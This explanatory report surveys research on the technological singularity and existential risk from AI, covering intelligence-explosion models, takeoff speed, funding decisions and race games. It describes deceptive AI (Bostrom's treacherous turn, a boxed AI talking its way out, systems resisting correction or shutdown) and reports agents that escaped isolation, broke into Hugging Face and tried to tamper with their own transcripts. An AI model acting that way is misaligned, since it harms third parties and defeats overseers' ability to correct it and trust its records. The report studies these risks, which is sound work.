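# Research on the technological singularity and existential risk from AI

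## What is research on the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people make technology change too fast for humans to predict or steer. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and forecasters have studied whether such a period could come, how and when it would begin, and what people should do beforehand. Many of them work on these questions because they think human survival may depend on the answers.

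The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Later writers gave the word at least three different meanings.

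### One word, three ideas

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition people often leave out when they quote him. Good still wanted the machine built, and Gizmodo recounts that he opened the paper by tying human survival to building it early.

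Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. AI systems help design their successors, which then contribute more to the design of the next systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from each cycle add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop can also slow down and stop. It becomes an intelligence explosion only if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

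The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more concerned with what people can foresee. Humans can adapt thousands of times faster than animals, which are limited to about the speed of natural selection, because humans can try things out in their heads. Vinge expected a similar gap between humans and any smarter minds that came from computers, networks, brain–computer links or biology, and he thought human models of the world would fail at that point. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

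The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as the steep part of a smooth curve. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. By this estimate, the twentieth century made about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will make about 20,000 years' worth. In his view, growth stays finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture", and looks like a break only to people who have not merged with their machines. He expected most of the change to come through that merger.

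Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished these ideas in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute. The ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that they will continue after superhuman minds arrive. Good's explosion would sharply accelerate those trends, because research would start to run at the speed of transistors. If Vinge's horizon is absolute, nobody can predict either the trends or the course of an explosion.

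The absolute horizon looks like the weakest of these claims. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. But a poor player can still predict who will win. Vinge was less strict than the doctrine named after him, since he reasoned by analogy about what might follow the singularity and listed human extinction among the possibilities.

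People still confuse the different meanings of "singularity". In July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quoted Altman as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity". In October, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture with the same message in *Import AI 477*. He had given it to economists and officials at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark quoted Vinge, but he told the audience to expect faster progress across all of science, which is closer to Kurzweil. Part of his evidence was that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. That is a large acceleration of one part of AI research, but Good's intelligence explosion also requires each generation of AI to speed up the making of the next.

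Good's idea matters most for existential risk because it describes a mechanism that would limit how long people have to prepare. If years of AI progress happened in months, people would have little time to notice that a powerful system was pursuing the wrong goal, and less to correct it. They would have to do most of the useful work before the loop started. On Kurzweil's curve, people have longer to adapt and advance along with the technology, while a strict horizon leaves them nothing definite to plan for. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of the word. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, in effect does the same when he describes it as rapidly accelerating growth in the intelligence of artificial agents, so the two sides are at least arguing about the same thing.

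### The basic vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe as long as the survivors could rebuild.

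Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Such a system would outdo the best biologists at biology, the best generals at strategy, and so on through the professions. A chess computer does not qualify because it excels only at chess. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

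Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell the best-known example of failure, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as it can, and it converts the Earth, including people, into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown does not help, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and keeps recounting with all the resources it can seize. The machine need not hate anyone to do this. The Singularity Institute attributed the danger to indifference, because humans need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses for them.

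AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly it then goes from roughly human level to far beyond. On timelines, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. On takeoff speed, he thought the later climb to superintelligence might reasonably take years, though he rested his argument on the more cautious "decades". One estimate doesn't determine the other, so someone may expect human-level AI only late this century and still expect a takeoff of days.

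### What the researchers do

Some of this research relies on argument alone. Chalmers rewrote Good's reasoning as a chain of premises: there will be AI at the human level, then AI above the level of any human, then superintelligence. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, reluctance or deliberate ban keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. This format is useful because a sceptic has to deny either a particular premise or that "intelligence" names a single thing that anyone could compare across systems. But it cannot establish the size of each step, and the move from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence depends on that size.

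Researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematical models. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an early one in 1985, and Chalmers gives a version of it. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would pass every finite level within four years.

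Physical limits would stop the growth long before it became infinite, but the more doubtful assumption is that every doubling requires the same amount of thought. If each one requires twice as much thought as the last, the faster researchers only keep pace. Every doubling then takes two years, indefinitely, and the explosion becomes ordinary steady growth. Yudkowsky later called this question about the returns to reinvested intelligence "intelligence explosion microeconomics" and described it as an open problem. More recent models split the feedback loop into parts. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Software would probably speed up first, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If the software loop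 were too weak to cause an explosion alone, software and chip technology together might still cause one.

Forecasters who put dates and probabilities on these events need measurements. One source is PostTrainBench, which researchers presented in *Oral Session II* (2026) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training, the later stage of work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. A high score would mean that AI can do one real job in AI research. It would not show that AI had begun to improve itself recursively, since a better component need not make the whole system better at research, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) objects, as its title indicates, that the evaluations behind claims of recursive self-improvement examine the product rather than the recursion.

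Other researchers ask what governments and companies should do if the danger is real. Vinge's essay has an early and rather bleak example. He considered locking a superhuman machine away and letting people examine its answers, but suggested that this would fail. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also considered building rules into the machine, but decided that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer more capable, dangerous machines. The only option he had left was to influence how the transition began.

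Singularity research is easily confused with a neighbouring field, in which engineers are trying to build AI that improves itself. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on the algorithmic foundations of self-improving AI. ICLR's workshop site calls recursive self-improvement "a concrete systems problem", and ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 entries. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap published in November, sets out seven milestones on the way to reliable recursive self-improvement. Singularity researchers study whether such a process could run away and what to do about it. The two fields still overlap. PostTrainBench, for example, appeared at the ICLR workshop, and forecasters can treat a score on it as a warning while engineers use the same score as a target.

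For decades, the singularity was discussed mostly in essays. Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers notes that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time, and that later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Academic interest followed, and Chalmers had 26 contributions to answer in his reply to critics of *The Singularity*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide publicity, which Burden et al. think may have helped attract researchers and funding. By 2026, executives of leading AI companies were announcing the singularity, and in June of that year President Trump signed an order asking companies to share AI products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release.

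### When research lowers a risk

Research can get the attention of presidents and chief executives without making anyone safer. It reduces a risk only if it produces a true belief, the belief leads someone to act differently, and that action lowers the risk. In a hypothetical example, if a study has a 50% chance of being right, a 20% chance of changing what anyone does if it is right, and a 50% chance that the change helps, it has a 5% chance of making the world safer in this way. Such a study may still be worth funding when extinction is at stake. But this calculation leaves out the harm that studies can do when people act on a false belief or act badly on a true one.

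A belief about when the singularity will arrive can be false. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky extrapolated the trend in computer hardware and predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and dropped the argument. A donor who had trusted that date would have funded quick fixes and rejected any project that needed thirty years.

The belief can be true and still have no effect. Good wrote in 1965 that the outcome would depend on whether people could control an ultraintelligent machine. If he was right, the warning came in plenty of time, but for decades hardly anyone acted on it. Research can also seem to have had an effect when it didn't, as when a company adopts a safety test that researchers recommended but that its customers would have insisted on anyway.

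People can also act on a true belief without lowering the risk. For example, a government might correctly conclude that superhuman AI is deadly and ban anyone from building it. Vinge thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so compelling that such a law would only ensure that somebody else built it first. If he was right, the ban would change who builds it, and the new builder may be less careful.

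## Why might preventing a catastrophe require such research?

Most dangerous technologies became safer because people studied accidents and changed later designs, as engineers did with boilers and aircraft. Researchers have offered four main arguments for treating AI differently and studying an intelligence explosion before it happens: people may get no second try, safeguards may take too long to build, the right safety work depends on takeoff speed, and the stakes justify study even if the danger is unlikely.

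### No second try

Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system far more capable than people could keep them from correcting it or switching it off.
2. If it had the wrong goals, it would have a reason to do so, because corrections would get in the way of those goals.
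3. Tests on weaker systems may fail to reveal the wrong goals.
4. So people have to get the goals right before any system becomes that capable, and they cannot learn how from a failure.

Testing, the obvious safeguard, may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because an AI that behaves well in tests while it is weak may behave differently once it is powerful. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who train an AI to bring about smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and every test goes well. Once it is powerful enough, it may find it easier to cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces. Bostrom described a worse case, the "treacherous turn", in which a weak system works out that people will trust it only if it behaves well, so it does so until nobody can stop it.

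*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI developers with the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose team started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. The number of neutrons in Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the others, called prompt neutrons, had multiplied on their own by the same factor of 1.0006 per generation, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Someone who had just added uranium to see what happened might not have had the chance to learn from the result. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, and he did not offer the pile as evidence that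 AI will explode. But he thought researchers could still hope to answer cruder questions, such as whether self-improvement would fizzle out or run away.

The argument would fail if AI systems reliably went wrong in small ways before they could go wrong in a big one. They do sometimes go wrong in small ways. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had about 1,200 of its agents take hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. OpenAI found out, and outside investigators could study what the agents had done.

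This was trial and error, and people learned from it. They may have learned something that theory had missed. The computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated several of the safety failures of the past two years. But what people learned applies to stronger systems only if those systems fail in similar ways, and agents that try to edit their own records are already making failures harder to study. The argument therefore supports only the claim that people can learn a great deal from failures up to some level of capability. They cannot tell how close that level is from the failures they survive.

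### Years of preparation, months of change

People may also survive a first mistake but have no time to respond to it. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to set up. A government that began work once an intelligence explosion was under way would finish after the dangerous systems had arrived. They conclude that governments have to prepare in advance and carry out those preparations as evidence comes in.

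MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

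Some delays don't depend on how fast people think, so even a brilliant AI adviser would not shorten them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US medicines regulator, which met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

Even if AI progresses rapidly, danger may not arrive as quickly, because a superhuman system would still need time for experiments, factories and supply chains, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Clark and Favaro, both of Anthropic, make a similar point in a post that Conitzer quotes. They expect slow processes outside the laboratory to set the pace of most people's lives. For example, AI cannot hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. This slowness ought to reassure people about factories, but it ought to worry them about legislation because it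 also delays safeguards.

Whether attackers or defenders move faster depends on the hazard. Both can use AI in computer security, so they may keep pace with each other. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each person individually. The argument from delay is strongest for hazards of this kind. It also gives research a practical use, which is to work out which safeguards take longest and when to activate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, because each advance may otherwise look too modest to justify an alarm. Their example is the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

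### Takeoff speed and the choice of safety work

If takeoff lasts ten years, people can examine each generation of AI, fix the problems they find and pass laws as they go. If it lasts ten weeks, they have to rely on whatever they finished beforehand. Since nobody can fund every kind of safety work, people need some idea of how fast takeoff will be to decide which work to fund.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, reviewed the evidence for an intelligence explosion in a 2012 chapter and recommended ways to make a controlled one more likely than an uncontrolled one. They mainly advised speeding up work that reduces risk relative to work that increases it. This advice applies however fast AI advances, but it leaves open which safety work should come first.

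Chalmers's 2010 paper has an example in which speed matters. He considered raising AI systems inside a simulated world and letting them out only after people had studied them. Sealing that world perfectly would be pointless, he observed, because people could not see inside, and anything that lets them see in also gives the system a way to influence them. Inspection through an imperfect seal would still take time. On the schedule of Solomonoff's model, inspectors would have three months for the fourth generation and less than six days for the eighth.

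Yudkowsky sorted questions about an intelligence explosion by whether an answer would change policy and whether anyone was likely to find it. He considered how fast AI would grow around the human level a promising question, because the growth rate determines whether the world has time to react. He also wanted to know whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, since smooth growth would let people worry less about systems that are improving slowly. He thought knowing when advanced AI would arrive would be more useful than almost anything else, but he doubted anyone could find out: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

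### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when someone learns something before making it.

A funder can pay for one of two safety plans. Plan A is to develop alignment methods that have to be ready before takeoff starts. Plan B is to use inspectors and laws to deal with problems as they appear. The funder thinks takeoff has a 30% chance of being fast. The table shows how many percentage points each plan would take off the risk of catastrophe.

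| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Plan B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76 |

Without any research, the funder should choose plan B, whose expected result is slightly better than plan A's. If researchers could determine the takeoff speed for certain, the funder would choose plan A for a fast takeoff and plan B for a slow one. The expected result would rise to 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.30, so perfect knowledge is worth 0.54 points.

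Researchers make mistakes, so suppose they are right 80% of the time, whether takeoff is fast or slow. There is a 24% chance that takeoff is fast and they report it as fast, a 14% chance that it is slow and they report it as fast, a 56% chance that it is slow and they report it as slow, and a 6% chance that it is fast and they report it as slow. A funder who follows their report can expect 0.24 × 2.0 + 0.14 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 1.0 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 1.08 points. If the researchers are right only 60% of the time, the funder can expect 0.86 points, which is still 0.10 more than with no study.

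The example is favorable to research, though. Plan B is better than plan A only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below 4/13, or about 31%. At 30%, the funder is almost indifferent, so weak evidence is enough to change the choice. If the chance is instead 90%, plan A has an expected result of 1.82 and plan B has one of 0.28. When researchers who are right 60% of the time report a slow takeoff, the chance of a fast one falls only to about 86%, and the funder still chooses plan A. Their study can't change the decision, so it has no value. Researchers would have to be right more than 95% of the time for their report to change it.

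In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he would gain little from a formal model that predicted a rapid intelligence explosion, even a convincing one, because he already expected it and would not act differently. A model that proved him wrong would be extremely valuable to him, but he did not expect to see one. He still wanted somebody to build the model, partly because it might persuade academics who had not followed the informal arguments. Such research may also be very useful to a government that has not made up its mind.

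The value of a study also depends on its cost and on what other plans are available. If the 60% study used a tenth of the budget, and the plans became proportionally less effective, the expected result would fall from 0.86 to 0.77, which is hardly better than skipping the study. If someone devised a third plan that lowered the risk by 0.9 points at either speed, it would beat both of the others, and the 60% study would add almost nothing. Funders sometimes do better to look for a plan that works at either speed than to study which speed to expect.

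### When nobody can fill in the table

The funder in the example knows what could happen and how well each plan would work, but Conitzer thinks that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, and some wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

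Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining different outcomes. If the process does not stall, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that easily hacks and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. It might produce AI that runs factories and builds robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. Or it might produce AI that understands the world so differently that people could not give it useful instructions even if it asked for them. Conitzer compares this to asking your dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

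Better cybersecurity would help a lot in the first of these worlds and very little in the last. Conitzer does not know of a good argument for expecting one rather than another, and would like some clarity before anyone starts the process. This is a reason to do more basic research than most forecasters do. It is also embarrassing for the field that, decades after Good's 1965 paper, a room full of people who care about the subject could not agree on what they were afraid of.

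Competition makes the gap in knowledge more serious. Many people describe the race to build self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if neither had. Some people at the FAR.AI event disputed this, so Conitzer analysed a game in which two parties each decide whether to start the process.

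Simple payoffs reproduce his results. A party gains 1 by starting, but each start causes both parties an expected harm of *r*. Suppose both start. If the harms add up, each party gets 1 − 2*r*. If they don't, for example because one runaway AI would do all the damage that two could do, each gets 1 − *r*. A party that holds back while the other starts gets −*r* whether or not the harms add up, and if neither starts, both get 0.

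| Harm per start (*r*) | If the harms add up | If they do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither wants to start | Stag Hunt |

Suppose each party that starts gains 1 but causes a harm of 3/4 to both parties, and these harms add up. A party that starts alone gets 1/4, which is better than the 0 it gets if neither starts. If the other party has already started, joining in gives −1/2, which is better than the −3/4 from staying out. So both start, and each loses 1/2. If the harm is 3/2 instead, a party loses by starting even when it is sure to be the only one, so a selfish party that understood the danger would not start.

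In a Stag Hunt, each party prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and will chase a hare if they doubt their partners. The same pattern arises when the harm is 3/2 and is no greater if both parties start. A party that expects the other to hold back prefers to hold back too, since 0 is better than −1/2. A party that expects the other to start prefers to start as well, because it will suffer the harm anyway and starting at least brings the gain.

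These games call for different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise is useless unless somebody can punish the party that breaks it. In a Stag Hunt, inspections may be enough, because neither side wants to start if it can see that the other has not. If starting harms even a party that acts alone, people mainly need to find this out in time. But the players decide based on their estimates of the harm, which may be wrong. Two governments that estimate it at 1/4 when it is really 3/2 will both start, so researchers who correct the estimate could change the outcome without any treaty.

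Other game theorists have reached compatible results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper treats the cost of unaligned superintelligence as known, but conjectures that different beliefs about this cost would affect whether a moratorium is rational. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) found that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

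These models don't predict what actual governments will do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists some of the simplifications: a real race would have more than two players and more than one move, and a ruling party that faces an election every four years may want something different from what its country needs. The models do show that "race" is an incomplete description of the problem, because how rivals should deal with each other depends on facts about the danger that nobody has yet measured.

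### High stakes and low odds

Someone could accept all of this and still consider an intelligence explosion very unlikely. The argument from stakes is that research is worth funding anyway, because an existential catastrophe would be an immense loss, its probability is not negligible, and research costs little by comparison. Chan and colleagues reason this way when they acknowledge much uncertainty but call for serious attention because the stakes are high. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which must be bought before a fire starts, although they think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century.

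Simple arithmetic makes the argument attractive. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone alive would die, the expected loss would be about eight million lives. Research that removed just 1% of this risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify almost any research budget.

The same calculation causes trouble when it includes future people. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. Then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and almost any story about how humanity might end outweighs a real hospital. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls a version of this problem the "naming game". Anyone can nearly always name another disaster with high stakes and a low probability. The best-known case is Pascal's Wager, the argument that you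 should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. Critics reply that you can just as well name a god who punishes believers forever. Thorstad wants extensive argument before anyone assigns a substantial probability to a strange claim, and thinks that making up a number does not provide it.

This objection defeats the argument from stakes if that argument has no other support, but it doesn't rule out work on unlikely dangers in general. US regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. That goal doesn't rely on Pascal's Wager, because engineers can estimate the risk from data on pumps, valves and past failures. An estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion likewise needs evidence about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*,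 includes the singularity among the main debates in AI ethics, but warns that people who work in ethics and policy probably tend to overestimate the threats from a new technology.

The stakes may also be less lopsided than the largest estimates imply. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) presented a simple model in which reducing existential risk has a large value but not an overwhelming one. To illustrate, if humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself in every century, it can expect to survive about nine more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of only one century, because the later risks would remain. Astronomical values require the assumption that the danger will fall sharply later on. The argument from stakes can therefore justify a research budget only alongside a credible probability estimate, and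 it does not justify neglecting everything else.

### Could the work wait?

Even a serious danger may be a bad subject for research today, because researchers studying AI systems that do not exist yet may solve the wrong problem, and future AI might solve the actual problem very quickly.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of labour to reduce existential risk, Ord called the first worry nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI was critical, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

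Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable if people did them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it has trained hundreds of specialists for the wrong job. Skills and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner, and an hour spent recruiting may yield a hundred hours of labour later. Ord also gave a reason to begin some specific research early, though he was less sure how much it mattered. Some research has to go through its stages in order, however many people join at the end, just as builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth.

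By this reasoning, research on whether and how an explosion could happen should be among the first work done, because it helps people choose a direction, and detailed safety techniques should come later. But twelve years ago, Ord assumed that 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk from AI would arrive, based on surveys that put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems carry out AI research projects of several months by mid-2028. If these are even roughly right, the later period for which Ord wanted to save specific research has begun. The systems that researchers need to study, or at least their close predecessors, already exist.

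MacAskill and Moorhouse accept only part of the sceptic's case for waiting for help from later AI. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence turns out misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can handle everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI may soon make most of the effort of searching for new drugs by hand redundant, and that most work on advanced nanotechnology can probably wait too.

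Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. When superintelligence arrived, that group would control it, and nobody else could use it to restore the old order. Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and such rules can last for decades. The last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and decision-makers who have never heard of an intelligence explosion may not be able to catch up once one starts.

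In one example, the United States and China might agree that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will share power, while neither knows who will win. Most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of an enormous prize to a one-in-five chance of all of it. After the race, the winner would have no reason to sign. Even a superintelligence could not restore that bargaining position, so people would have to understand the situation before they knew who would win.

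Alignment is the research that AI companies would most like to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working on their own, have found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts had, but that nobody has yet solved the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI. Conitzer welcomes the help but thinks that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because people would still have to align the system that does the research. This would be the last alignment work they ever did, and he doubts that they can do it well without knowing what kind of outcome they are trying to avoid. His impression is that even the most enthusiastic supporters of automating alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

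## What has the research found about whether AI could rapidly improve itself?

Nobody has shown that AI could or couldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers have worked out what would have to be true for one to happen, but some of their estimates of the key numbers meet those conditions and others don't.

### A loop with a speed limit

In Solomonoff's model, computing speed reaches infinity after four years only because there is no limit to how short a doubling can be. In practice, developers have to wait for training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can last three months or more for a leading model. If every doubling took at least three months, computing speed would not reach infinity after four years.

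The first four doublings then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ = 3.75 years and make computers 16 times as fast. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed then grows 16-fold each year and never becomes infinite. Even so, after ten years computers would be about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

A speed limit can therefore prevent a singularity while still allowing most of the intelligence explosion. But both versions of the model assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and most recent work has tried to replace that assumption with a more realistic one.

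### When ideas get harder to find

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that a system with twice the *A* does the same work with half the computing power. Let *L* be the number of researchers. Jones's equation for how fast *A* improves is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where δ is the productivity of a researcher and ^ marks a power. The term λ covers duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The term β covers "fishing out": people catch the easy ideas first. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve software by the same percentage every year forever. If β is above 0, the same team manages a smaller percentage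 each year.

If AI did all the research, *L* would be the number of AI researchers that the available computers could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a person a day. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, those computers could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

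If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. So *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Put this into Jones's equation, divide both sides by *A*, and you get the percentage growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

With computing power fixed, growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. For example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and 32% more time when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8.

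Researchers express this threshold using two different quantities, both called *r*. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the returns to research effort, λ/β (unrelated to the harm *r* in Conitzer's game). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the total power of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t*, which is 1 + λ − β. This report calls Ord's exponent *p*. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2. Both equal 1 exactly when λ = β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but putting one into a formula meant for the other gives the wrong speed.

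### What it takes to reach infinity

When *p* is above 1, the equation has a mathematical singularity, in which *A* grows to infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on assuming that improvement is continuous. In practice, developers build a system, put it to work, and use the results to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

No single trip can turn a finite *A* into an infinite one, so to reach infinity by a certain date, AI would have to complete infinitely many trips before then, as it does in Solomonoff's original model. According to Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains to an infinite one. Generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite.

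Whether there is a singularity depends more on how quickly the trips get shorter than on how much each one increases *A*. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the *n*th trip adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

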